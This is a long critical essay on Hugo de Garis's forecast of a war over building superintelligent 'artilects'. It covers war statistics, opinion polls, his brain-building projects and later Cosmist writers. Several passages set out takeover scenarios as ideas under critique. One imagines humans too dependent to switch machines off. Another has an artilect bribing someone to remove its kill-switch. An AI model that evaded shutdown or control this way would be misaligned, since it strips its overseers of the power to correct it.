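In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, including small ones. Among the larger wars, those ten times as deadly were about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset found that the whole record, including the two world wars and the relative peace since, was consistent with an unchanging pattern.

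Under such a pattern the record still rises, because a longer period gives more chances for an enormous war. The typical record for the 280 years from 1810 to 2090 would be about four times that for the first 135. If the Second World War was a typical record for those 135 years, the record by 2090 would be around 300 million deaths, well short of billions. Clauset's model gives a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, or roughly a 5 per cent chance in any century. The chance of a billion deaths in total would be higher, since battle deaths exclude most civilians. Both estimates assume that the pattern holds for wars far larger than any that has happened.

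In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. De Garis was therefore right that a modern war could cause gigadeath, even without weapons from the late twenty-first century. But countries have had the power to kill billions for decades and haven't used it, so having that power doesn't show that gigadeath is the normal result of a major war.

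### Why Cyborgs would make it worse

De Garis thinks it is naive to expect people who want to become artilects themselves to prevent the war. If everyone joined the machines, there would be no humans left to threaten and no Terrans to object, but he argues that this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. Rich countries would move faster than poor ones, and millions of people would refuse to change at all.

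He also thinks that Cyborgs would make the Terrans more paranoid, because an implant of a few cubic millimetres would be invisible from outside and the Terrans couldn't easily tell Cyborgs from ordinary people. He gives the example of a mother who puts such an implant in her newborn baby. In his view she has in effect killed the child, since only about a trillionth of its mental capacity would remain human. In the 2008 paper he adds that the growing number of Cyborgs would make the Terrans attack sooner.

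In his claim about the baby, de Garis again measures a person by how much processing they do. A child with a vast additional mind might still love its mother. His point about recognition is stronger, because it affects whether a ban could work. Inspectors can count data centres, but they would have to scan people's heads to find implants, and many people would resist that even if they had nothing to hide. Without knowing how many artilects already existed, the Terrans couldn't tell how much time they had left.

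Ray Kurzweil, who debated de Garis on a BBC programme called *Human V2.0*, expects people to merge with their machines gradually, so that the two never become opposing sides. De Garis's reply about unequal rates doesn't quite answer this. People already live beside others who are far richer or better armed, usually without a war of extermination. They need some assurance that the stronger party will leave them alone. Early implants that restored sight or memory could help by giving most families a Cyborg they trusted. But de Garis's implants would jump from nothing to trillions of times the human level, leaving little time for trust to develop. He admits that this way of avoiding war is "harder to judge" than the others.

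Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, a review of a book by Kevin Warwick, reports that Warwick too saw becoming cyborgs as humanity's only hope against the machines. De Garis, by contrast, thought cyborgs would give people another reason to kill each other.

### Takeover without a war

Other critics doubted that machines would ever threaten to rule. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, tried to explain why such ideas are "silly", and was surprised that so many well-educated people took them seriously. Many leading AI researchers now take them seriously too. Even if Malcolm was right, an artilect war could still happen, because people can fight over a danger that doesn't exist, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons it turned out not to have.

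Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, objects that de Garis, Warwick and Hans Moravec confuse what is possible with what is inevitable. The most intelligent people don't rule human societies, so intelligence alone wouldn't give robots power, and there is no reason to assume robots would want it. This counts more against Warwick than against de Garis because, as Whitby notices, the motives in de Garis's prediction belong to humans who favour robots. Whitby regards human malevolence as a familiar problem, separate from a robot takeover. In de Garis's scenario the two are connected, because people choose both to build the machines and to fight about building them.

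Warwick took the machines more seriously than either of these critics. In an article for Times Higher Education, he predicted "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. He thought that people would depend on the machines too much to switch them off, and that a country that switched off its military computers would be defenceless against one that didn't.

De Garis told Bruno Bayley that he rejects this "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines, because people will become alarmed before the machines are really clever. Warwick's point about dependence is a good reason to doubt him. Alarm leads to a preventive war only if people can see when they must act and can bear the consequences of acting then. De Garis himself uses the term "creeping Cosmism" for the way every institution will want its computers to be "just a little smarter". No single improvement would harm the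 Terrans as much as a war, so at each step they would have a reason to wait. De Garis relies on an accident to interrupt this process. If the accidents were small enough for people to get used to them, humans could lose control of the machines without first fighting each other.

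## How many people would choose to build artilects

The war de Garis predicts between two mass movements would need many people on each side. In the 2001 manuscript, he imagines a reader asking whether anyone in their right mind would choose to be a Cosmist, and he answers that millions will. His evidence is a series of votes he held at his public lectures.

### The lecture votes

De Garis had expected about 10 per cent of his listeners to side with the Cosmists and 90 per cent with the Terrans, but the votes split 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. In 2008 he reported the same range and gave the question, which asked whether people felt "personally that humanity should build artilects, these godlike massively intelligent machines", even though the machines might decide, "in a highly advanced form", to wipe out humanity. Listeners could answer only yes or no.

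The question mentioned extinction, so everyone who voted yes had been informed of the possibility. But like de Garis's definition of a Cosmist, it didn't include a figure for the risk or an option to wait.

Neither the manuscript nor the 2008 paper gives the dates of the votes or says how many people took part. The audiences were probably also unusual. One of de Garis's correspondents had heard him speak at the University of Melbourne's computer science department, where enthusiasm for clever machines is presumably more common than elsewhere. Self-selection alone could explain the results that surprised him. Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 are Cosmists and 900 are Terrans, as he first guessed. If 9 per cent of the Cosmists attend the lecture but only 1 per cent of the Terrans do, there will be nine of each and the vote will be tied.

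The lecture may also have changed people's minds. They had just listened to a man who longed to see artilects built but told them to expect billions of deaths, so it's hard to say which way he moved them. If they voted by raising their hands, seeing how their neighbours voted may have influenced them too.

De Garis expected human-level machines to take decades, so many of his listeners could assume that they would be dead before anyone switched on an artilect. They could vote yes expecting other people to bear the risk.

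### Torn or guessing

De Garis explains the even split by saying that most people, like him, are "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the thought of the war. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he asks himself whether he is a Cosmist or a Terran and answers, "I'm both", adding that he suspects nearly everyone is a bit of each.

Another explanation is that people were more or less guessing. Many had probably never thought about the question before that day, and people can raise a hand without having a settled opinion. If 100 people decided by tossing coins, the split would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96% of the time.

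De Garis could have tested these explanations by asking the same people twice. If they were guessing, about half would change their answers. If they were torn, their answers would depend on what they had just heard, and more of them would side with the Cosmists after a lecture about exploring the galaxy than after one about their grandchildren dying.

Both explanations count against de Garis's conclusion that such an even split will make the artilect war "all the more divisive and bitter". A vote can be tied because half the voters worship artilects and the other half would kill to prevent them, or because every voter is torn between the two sides. Only the first kind of tie is likely to lead to a war, since people drawn to both sides are good candidates for a compromise.

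De Garis didn't expect the split to last. His "gut feeling" was that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is a powerful emotion. He thought many well-informed people might keep some sympathy for the Cosmists' more abstract ideas. If he was right, the votes show how people feel before they are frightened, and are a poor guide to how many would vote for artilects, let alone fight for them, once the machines were close.

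### What the public wants

Pollsters have since asked larger and more representative groups about superhuman AI, though not in de Garis's words. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of the technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Some 64 per cent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after proving it safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. Asked about AI that would merely match human experts, a majority again chose "never" or "not until it is safe", and the institute classed just under one in ten as "bought in".

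These people were ambivalent in the way de Garis described. Majorities thought that the benefits of advanced AI were good reasons to develop it and that the risks were good reasons not to. But they didn't divide evenly, probably because they could choose delay. Those who knew most about AI were even more likely than the rest to see the risks as good reasons to hold back. De Garis, however, had predicted that many people would come to favor building artilects as they learned what artilects could become.

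The 64 per cent aren't all Terrans, since some of them would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe. The 5 per cent aren't necessarily Cosmists either, because a person may want fast development while believing the danger is imaginary. According to the Future of Life Institute, two thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. People who expected such harm and still wanted fast, unregulated development made up at most 5 per cent of the sample, and probably less.

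De Garis's definition of a Cosmist sets no minimum risk, so it could also cover people who want superhuman AI under heavy regulation. But even if everyone outside the 64 per cent counted as a Cosmist on this reading, they would make up 36 per cent, which is below the range he reported from his lectures.

A campaign group might be expected to get a cautious answer, since almost anybody can agree to "safety first", but other pollsters have found similar caution with different questions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters polled in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. De Garis would have told them that they couldn't have one. When a correspondent suggested putting a bomb inside each machine, he replied that a clever artilect would bribe someone to remove it, perhaps with a cure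 for cancer, and that if the artilect were a network, destroying it might do as much damage as destroying the internet. The voters' demand for a guarantee is hard to reconcile with building something uncontrollable by definition, though they weren't asked to choose between an artilect without an off switch and no artilect.

Few Americans want AI to advance faster than it does. According to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent of adults thought in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent weren't sure. They were judging present AI, which includes chatbots and photo editors as well as anything that might become an artilect, so some of the 63 per cent may have been thinking about their jobs or their children's schoolwork.

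Even so, many Americans reject a taboo on making intelligent machines. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2 per cent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. About two thirds agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", which is close to the hope behind de Garis's "human striving" argument. People can share that hope and still want someone to control the machines.

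Americans are also gloomier about AI than many other people. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. De Garis expected the two countries to race to build intelligent weapons, so a forecast based on American opinion alone could be badly wrong. But the Chinese figure doesn't show that Cosmism would be popular there, because people can like AI products without accepting a risk of human extinction.

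### What AI researchers think

People who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public. In a comparison Pew published in 2025, 56 per cent of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of 5,410 American adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) later asked 1,330 adult citizens about the next decade and also found 17 per cent expecting a positive effect, with 42 per cent expecting a negative one.

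The gap is wider still among people trying to build machines with general intelligence. The writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended a 2011 conference on the subject, part of a series at which de Garis had presented his paper three years earlier. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied, and that about 85 per cent of the respondents thought such machines would benefit humankind. The group was small and self-selected, but probably much like some of de Garis's audiences.

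Whether researchers recognise the danger is a better test of Cosmism in the full sense than optimism alone. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

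So a large share of the researchers believed that AI research might lead to everyone's death, and most of them presumably carried on. This fits de Garis's picture better than any poll of the public does. But it doesn't show that they are Cosmists, since Grace's team didn't ask whether the benefits were worth the risk. A researcher may work on making AI safer, think that resigning would change nothing, or study a kind of AI that could never threaten anybody. De Garis's question would separate these people from those who would knowingly take the gamble, but nobody seems to have put it to a large sample of researchers.

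### How bad people think extinction would be

Pollsters don't appear to have asked a representative sample whether it would be acceptable for superior machines to replace humanity. The nearest evidence comes from psychological studies of how people judge human extinction itself.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The psychologists then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Fewer than a quarter of participants chose the difference between the second and third, which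 Parfit had argued was far greater because extinction also destroys everything humanity might go on to achieve.

Most of them seem to have been thinking about the victims. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half judged the final step worse. That share was about half when the psychologists prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters when they were told that any survivors would go on to build a far better world.

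These answers are a problem for both of de Garis's camps. His Terrans would fight a war that kills billions to prevent extinction, which won't appeal to people who think the first few billion deaths are the larger part of the disaster. His Cosmists ask people to care more about the future of a being that hasn't been built than about the deaths of people alive now. Most participants didn't give that much weight even to the future of their own species unless someone drew their attention to it.

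The last result suggests that people care about how good the future will be, which could give a Cosmist some encouragement. But the better future in the experiment was a human one, and it is unclear how many people would feel the same about a splendid future for machines. The sterilisation result suggests that many would still be troubled by humans being replaced, even if nobody were killed.

Later work also suggests that people are concerned but not fanatical. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports six studies in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. People wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but they thought the chance would have to be about 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority. De Garis assumes that the artilect debate will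 stir stronger passions than any earlier conflict because the whole species is at stake, but many people apparently don't respond to the stakes that way.

### How few Cosmists would be enough

If Cosmists in the full sense are a few per cent of the public, as the American surveys suggest, they will never win an election on the question, and de Garis's forecast of two great camps looks wrong. But he also thought it would take "only a few hundred dedicated Cosmist genii" to build artilects, so a small minority would be enough. Even three per cent of American adults is about eight million people.

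The number of Cosmists working where the machines are made matters more. If 3 per cent of the people qualified to work at an AI company were Cosmists, and they were ten times as likely as the others to take a job there, they would make up nearly a quarter of the staff. De Garis imagined a similar concentration in weapons laboratories, which might come to prefer applicants with Cosmist opinions.

Because the audiences were self-selected, de Garis's lecture votes are a poor guide to public opinion, but they may be a better guide to the views of those who would build artilects. Computer scientists who choose to attend a talk on artificial brains resemble the staff of an AI laboratory more than they resemble the electorate. If even a fifth of such people would go ahead at the risk of everyone's life, the opinion of everyone else would matter only if governments acted on it.

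That condition would be harder to meet if a few hundred people could do the work in secret on an asteroid. Training a leading AI system takes data centres that cost billions of dollars, so Cosmist engineers need investors to pay for them and governments to permit them. Most of those investors want profits and have no wish to serve a machine god. Cosmists could still have a great deal of influence inside a project that others fund for ordinary reasons, especially over decisions that outsiders don't understand or never hear about.

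## How seriously de Garis held his own doctrine

De Garis left a great deal of evidence about how seriously he held Cosmism, because he preached it in public and spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains. His words and his work sometimes support different conclusions.

### Longing and dread

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis writes, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He is frustrated that he won't live to see true artilects. He also lies awake looking for a realistic way to avoid gigadeath, and says he has never found one. He would be proud on his deathbed to be known as the father of the artificial brain, but he is horrified that history might call him the "father of gigadeath." The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he says living with the consequences taught him something about what genocide means.

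The complexity of the feelings de Garis describes suggests that he didn't invent them for effect. But he also says that he is "publicly" Terran and "privately" Cosmist, which is an odd claim to make in a book he wanted millions of people to read. He probably means that he campaigns for humanity to have the chance to stop the artilects but hopes that it won't take it. These positions are consistent, because he can want people to have a choice and still prefer one outcome.

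This position is much harder to reconcile with his ranking of artilects above people. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* equates one artilect with 10³⁶ people. If his warnings lowered the chance of a single artilect by one in a trillion, the expected loss at that rate would equal 10²⁴ people, which is trillions of times as many as have ever lived. Anyone who used that rate to make decisions would not have published the warnings. De Garis partly concedes this when he says that a true Cosmist would keep quiet. The ranking shows how badly he wanted artilects to exist, but he didn't base his decisions on it.

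He was also slow to take a side. For about ten years he presented both cases without choosing between them, until friends called him a hypocrite for expecting humanity to choose when he wouldn't. He thought "Fair enough" and chose Cosmism. Their complaint gave him no reason to think Cosmism was true, so it probably just got him to admit a preference he already had. He had raised the idea of a duty to build artilects as early as 1989. Even after choosing, he wrote that he was "not 100% Cosmist".

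Like the people who voted at his lectures, de Garis could favour the gamble without expecting to be alive for the result. He expected to live another 30 or 40 years and thought that artilects would take longer. He says he is so pessimistic that he is glad to be alive now, because at least he will die peacefully in his bed, whereas the war will probably kill his grandchildren. He seems to find that prospect terrible, as most people would, but his belief didn't require him to give anything up.

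### A practised campaigner

In June 2000 a notice about a Discovery Channel documentary on the artilect war went round a mailing list. Yudkowsky (2000) was then a young writer on AI, and later became one of the best-known opponents of building superhuman machines. He compared de Garis with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had published his own warning about new technologies that spring. His impression was that "it's all just a game to them" and that both men enjoyed looking concerned on television. He wrote that he saw no sign that they really cared about preventing the holocausts they foresaw.

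De Garis himself supplied some of the evidence for this suspicion. In his earlier campaign for "masculism", which taught him how to promote an ideology, he argued that husbands should stop supporting wives who expected to live off them. He called such wives "fluffies", the men who paid for them "robots", and women with careers "FIPs", for "financially independent persons". He warned that if men turned to FIPs, the fluffies would "rot on the shelf". By his count he appeared in the media more than 150 times in half a dozen countries.

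In both campaigns, de Garis divided people into camps, gave the camps memorable names that favoured his own side, and told journalists that a reckoning was coming. He also wanted a Hollywood blockbuster about artilects, and in 2001 he reported "significant nibbles" from filmmakers. By June 2012, according to Danaylov, he was technical consultant for a major film on species dominance due out the following year. He expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014, but that took about a decade longer.

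None of this shows that he was pretending. He gives a sensible reason for seeking publicity. The artilect question concerns everyone, he says, but scientists are less than one per cent of humanity and only about half the population reads books. He also describes his masculist training in the chapter meant to establish his credibility, where a cynic would have left it out. His habits as a publicist help explain why he offered two warring camps and billions of dead instead of a range of estimates, but a reader can discount the drama without concluding that he didn't believe the forecast.

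The publicity both hurt and helped de Garis. Peter Singer told him in an email that he couldn't decide between the "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time" views of his ideas. A literary agent found the manuscript "fantastical". But de Garis, who openly despised the culture in Kyoto, thought his laboratory there put up with him partly because he was making it famous. His warnings also made his work seem more important. When he confesses to feeling responsible as the planet's pioneering brain builder, he is also claiming to be one of the most important people alive.

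Yudkowsky's remark about prevention is more damaging than his remark about television. His phrase "no visible sign" is too harsh, because de Garis called for a world conference, lectured, wrote a book and tried to recruit Singer. But de Garis was trying to start a debate that he expected to end in the war, and he doesn't seem to have worked on any of the eight ways he listed for humanity to escape.

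Others who met him believed he was sincere. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Ben Goertzel's website from about 2001, says he predicted the war "apparently quite seriously" and praises his courage in facing large moral questions. It also calls him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". Joy warned against AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering while working on something else, but de Garis was building the same artificial brains that he warned might destroy the world.

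### Why he kept working

De Garis raises this objection himself and answers that stopping would be premature. He expects robots to free people from boring, dirty and dangerous jobs in the decades before machines come near human intelligence. He thinks humanity should be ready to decide once the machines "really do start becoming smart". When Bayley said that de Garis was making an artificial brain, he agreed and added that it would be tragic for humanity to freeze its development at its present level.

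De Garis's reasons for continuing his work are consistent, but they are little evidence of how strongly he believed in Cosmism. A convinced Cosmist would have kept working, but so would a researcher who wanted useful robots and thought artilects were a fantasy, or one who simply needed the salary. An action that only a Cosmist had reason to take would be clearer evidence of conviction.

De Garis came closest to making a sacrifice for his doctrine during his years in Japan. He writes that he hated the country and was lonely there, but stayed for eight years because his employer was paying for a machine that could evolve artificial brains. This was a real sacrifice, but he made it for artificial brains, which he hoped would bring him fame in his own lifetime, so it doesn't show what he would have given up for artilects.

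### The CAM-Brain machine

De Garis stayed for the CAM-Brain Machine, which the engineer Michael Korkin built for him in Colorado. It used programmable chips, whose wiring can be changed by sending them a string of digits, so that neural networks could evolve at electronic speed. Each network, or module, had about 1,000 artificial neurons and a single task. People would then connect thousands of modules into a brain that would control a life-sized robot kitten called Robokoneko.

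The plans shrank and slipped:

| Date | What de Garis planned or reported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001 | de Garis |
| 1997 | The machine, the kitten and a design for a 10,000-module brain by the end of the year, with household cleaning robots among the projects to follow after 1998 | Krasnow Institute |
| 1999 | The machine by the end of March, and an attempt that year at a brain with at most 40 million neurons | Krasnow Institute |
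| Early 2001 | Four machines, each with room for about 75 million neurons, but no artificial brain "to show off to people" | de Garis |

The machine was a real achievement. It could evolve a module in a few seconds, which de Garis estimated was as fast as 10,000 personal computers. Before it arrived, his team had evolved modules in simulation. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe one that detected a moving line, as some cells in a cat's brain do. In a run of about 90 steps, it fired 35 more times for a line moving down a 12-by-12 grid of neurons than for random dots.

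A brain needed tens of thousands of such modules, and people had to specify each one. De Garis and colleagues estimated half an hour per module, so four engineers would need two years to specify 32,000 of them. In Kyoto his manager usually allowed one person per project. The estimate also assumed that the modules would evolve as intended, but de Garis, who called the work a "black art", later admitted that some didn't evolve at all.

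De Garis argues in the manuscript that the people who laughed at him in 1993 would have stopped if they had seen the machine, because its 75 million neurons were within about a factor of ten of a billion. But 75 million was the number of neurons the machine's memory could hold, not the number it actually contained.

The robot kitten never received its planned artificial brain. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* describes the plan to connect the robot by radio to a brain stored in 1.25 gigabytes of computer memory. About two years later, the profile on Goertzel's website still listed a kitten with a billion neurons among de Garis's short-term goals, but mentioned serious funding problems. Starlab, his employer in Brussels, went bankrupt in 2001, and he published his last paper on the machine the following year.

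### The China-Brain project

De Garis tried again in China. In 2008 he received 3 million RMB (about $436,000) over four years to build the country's first artificial brain from about 15,000 evolved modules. The plan soon grew. *The China-Brain Project*, a progress report he wrote with Zhou and colleagues that October, gives a budget of 10.5 million RMB, a staff of about 20 people, and an expected total of between 10,000 and 50,000 modules.

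After six months the team had evolved modules that recognised faces and shoes. For the face test they photographed six people from five angles each. They trained a module on three pictures of one person and three each of two others, and it then recognised that person in pictures that weren't used in training. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time. These were reasonable first results, but the brain would need thousands of detectors, and the team hadn't yet written the software to connect them.

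The team also decided not to evolve the robot's movements, although de Garis had begun his career twenty years earlier by evolving networks that made stick legs walk. The robot was a commercial model with 25 motors, and its French manufacturer supplied software for controlling them, so the team used that.

The team hoped the finished robot would make a casual observer feel that it "has a brain behind it". De Garis had used almost the same words about his plans in 2001. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still describes a four-year effort to evolve tens of thousands of modules, but de Garis had retired in late 2010, before the four years were over. Neither the Japanese nor the Chinese project is known to have produced a complete artificial brain.

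These failures make his guilt look misplaced, though they don't mean he was insincere, since many honest researchers promise too much. A module that can distinguish a shoe from a face is very far from a machine that could exterminate humanity, and the engineers who later made AI powerful used other methods. If humans ever build artilects, de Garis's arguments will probably have contributed more than his circuits.

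De Garis's push for a national artificial brain program in China fits Cosmism better than anything he built. In the progress report, he wrote that China should try to dominate the artificial brain industry. He proposed a government agency modelled on NASA, with thousands of scientists and engineers, and said that plans were under way to win over the ministers of education and of science. He expected other countries to copy China quickly, which would create the kind of race he had earlier given as a reason why artilects would be so hard to stop.

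The progress report doesn't mention artilects, extinction or war. In this paper, at least, de Garis kept quiet, as he had said a true Cosmist would. He had presented *The Artilect War* to the same series of conferences seven months before he wrote the report, so he wasn't hiding his views. His request for a national agency in his own field is the best evidence that he was willing to act on his preference when he had the chance. An ambitious professor with no interest in artilects might have made the same request, but wouldn't have believed that the agency could help to bring about billions of deaths.

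### After the laboratory

In retirement de Garis argued for a world government and for deism, but he didn't build a Cosmist movement. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds, were the obvious recruits, but he fell out with them. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) reports an essay in which he called them delusional about the rise of machines more intelligent than humans. He singled out the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found. It hoped to design superhuman machines that would reliably be friendly to people, and de Garis had long thought that nobody could guarantee this.

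The quarrel suggests that he cared about the argument, since he could have kept some useful allies by saying less. But it left Cosmism without an organisation. Although he had predicted political parties, armed camps and a secret colony, he doesn't appear to have founded even a membership society. One reason may be that part of him didn't want the Cosmists to win. Judging by his own account of Japan, he was also better at addressing audiences than at working with colleagues.

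In later years de Garis also published antisemitic conspiracy theories. These don't affect the merits of his arguments about artilects, but they give readers good reason to distrust his judgement about politics and group behaviour, on which his forecast of war depends. They also make it harder to accept his appeal to Auschwitz as a sign of how deeply he felt about genocide.

AI has since advanced much faster than de Garis expected. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarises a 90-minute interview posted in June 2026, when he was in his late seventies. He is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions. He doubts that humans can stay in control of self-improving machines in the long run. He still divides people into Cosmists and Terrans and is still torn between the two positions.

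De Garis's position has hardly changed in 25 years, although he has lost two reasons to be comfortable with it. He can no longer be sure that he will die before the machines become dangerous. His reason for not stopping in 2001 was that the time to decide had not yet come, but AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. A wholehearted Cosmist would presumably be urging the companies on, and someone more afraid than hopeful would be asking governments to stop them. He has done neither, even though he can no longer leave the choice to a later generation, so his ambivalence seems to have been sincere all along.

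## Who took Cosmism up and who reached the same conclusion independently

De Garis didn't build a Cosmist movement, so his influence depended on people who read him, heard him lecture or worked with him. Many of them adopted his terms, but hardly any accepted his doctrine. Other people, some far more powerful than de Garis, have also said that machines should take over from humanity, and most of them seem to have reached that view without him.

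### The words without the doctrine

Transhumanists learned de Garis's terms early, through the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian group based in California. In 1997 Finney summarised de Garis's interview for the list and compared de Garis with Hans Moravec, who also imagined superhuman machines leaving for space. Moravec thought the machines would leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured, but de Garis expected violence much sooner. Finney took neither side, and noted that de Garis was still working on a million-neuron brain and had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

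Two years later den Otter (1999), in *Artilects & stuff*, told the list about a website where visitors could join a "Cosmists Team" or a "Terrans Team". De Garis, who described himself as both, apparently headed both teams. He had picked names that flattered the Cosmists, his own side, and they had an effect even on den Otter, who disagreed with him but wrote, "Guess I am a Terran then, though it sounds a bit Luddite."

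Researchers considered de Garis's ideas at the 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ben Goertzel co-edited the proceedings, which include de Garis's paper on the artilect war. But people in the field kept using the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", and few adopted "artilect".

Science-fiction writers made more use of Cosmism. In Orion's Arm, a fictional universe that many authors share, Cosmists are among the first people to worship AIs as gods. Some of its Cosmist sects expect an artilect war, but between unmodified humans and AIs rather than between the human factions de Garis described.

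The 2009 documentary *Transcendent Man*, about Ray Kurzweil, used de Garis as a dark contrast to Kurzweil's optimism. Another documentary, *Singularity or Bust*, followed de Garis and Goertzel around Hong Kong and Xiamen in the same year. These films are weak evidence that anyone agreed with de Garis, because a director could find him interesting without sharing his views.

De Garis's most enthusiastic readers may be opponents of AI. *Will a small tech elite pit themselves against the rest of humanity* (2015) announced that he would appear on the radio show of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. *Countdown to Gigadeath*, an article in a newsletter hostile to the technology industry, calls his vision of the future the most gruesome that transhumanists have produced and "the most honest". On this reading, he admits what other AI builders want but won't say. His distance from those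 builders makes this less convincing, since he quarrelled with the transhumanists and worked far from the laboratories that now lead the field.

The same article suggests that his real importance may be his effect on technology culture in China, where he worked until 2010. As evidence, it quotes Huang Tiejun, dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who told a conference that humanity is "only at one stage" and asked, "Why stop?" Huang sounds like a Cosmist here, but he also said that people need superintelligence for problems they can't solve themselves, which is a reason for building something useful to humans. He doesn't mention de Garis in the quoted passage, and having worked in the same country isn't evidence of influence.

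### Goertzel's Cosmism

Goertzel called de Garis a friend and worked with him on the artificial brain project in China, so he could easily have adopted de Garis's doctrine. In 2009 he began posting drafts of a book about what he called Cosmism. A reader of *What Is Cosmism?* asked whether Goertzel meant the Russian philosophy, de Garis's, or neither.

In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) gave Cosmism his own definition, a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, and admitted that he chose the word for want of a better one. He called de Garis's usage "generally harmonious" with his and described it by quoting a Wikipedia summary, in which Cosmists want to build strong AI and leave the Earth, and regard the fate of one species as insignificant. The summary doesn't mention that the machines might exterminate that species, so the doctrine Goertzel endorsed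 in print was milder than de Garis's. Goertzel must have known about this risk, because he had edited the proceedings in which de Garis described it.

The history of the name is uncertain. Goertzel traces it to Russian thinkers of the mid-1800s. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, credits the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and others around 1900. e-flux's *Issue #88 Editorial—Russian Cosmism* dates the label "Russian cosmism" to the last years of the Soviet Union, long after the main figures had died. The editorial names "Immortality and resurrection for all" as one of the Russians' central tenets, and Goertzel's views are much closer to that than to de Garis's.

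He devotes a chapter to whether Cosmism advocates human extinction, and answers that it doesn't. His main values are joy, growth and choice, and wiping people out by force would violate choice. He hopes humans will turn themselves into something more joyful, but he would let those who prefer to remain "legacy humans" do so, provided they don't hold everyone else back.

If he had to choose, Goertzel would prefer a joyful, free and growing world without humans to a static, depressing, fascist one run by them, and he says a Cosmist obviously would too. This is an easier choice than the one de Garis poses. Plenty of people who would never gamble humanity on an artilect might hesitate to preserve it under a permanent dictatorship, whereas de Garis's committed Cosmists would build artilects even if the human world were happy.

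Someone once asked Goertzel whether he would stop working on AI if he knew that it would directly harm a massive number of people. He answered that a path leading to massive destruction was probably a bad path, and that he could find a better one. That answer is sensible only if the builders discover the danger in time to change course. De Garis's Terrans worry that the builders won't discover it until they have switched the machine on.

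In one respect Goertzel is a Cosmist even by de Garis's definition. He wants to go ahead, he thinks a lasting guarantee of human well-being would be "bloody hard to come by", and he says that growth inevitably involves risk. But his main argument for speed is more protective of humans than anything in de Garis. He argues that armies and other groups are already developing dangerous technologies without coordination, so people with better intentions should hurry. He also raises, without fully endorsing, an extreme version of this argument: that humans need a benevolent AI as a babysitter.

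He also does not want the war. One of his principles is that fighting the "enemies" of Cosmism is probably a poor way to achieve its goals, because some solution usually benefits both sides.

People who want to stay human can refuse to upload, but they would still be in danger if somebody else's AI went wrong. If choice matters as much as Goertzel says, he needs to explain how people can consent to a risk that falls on everyone, which his chapter on extinction doesn't do.

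### Prisco and the cosmic engineers

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and former manager at the European Space Agency, drafted the ten "Cosmist Convictions" that open Goertzel's manifesto. They predict that people will merge with machines, upload their minds, spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". They also predict that some people will remain human. None of the ten mentions a risk that the machines will kill everyone.

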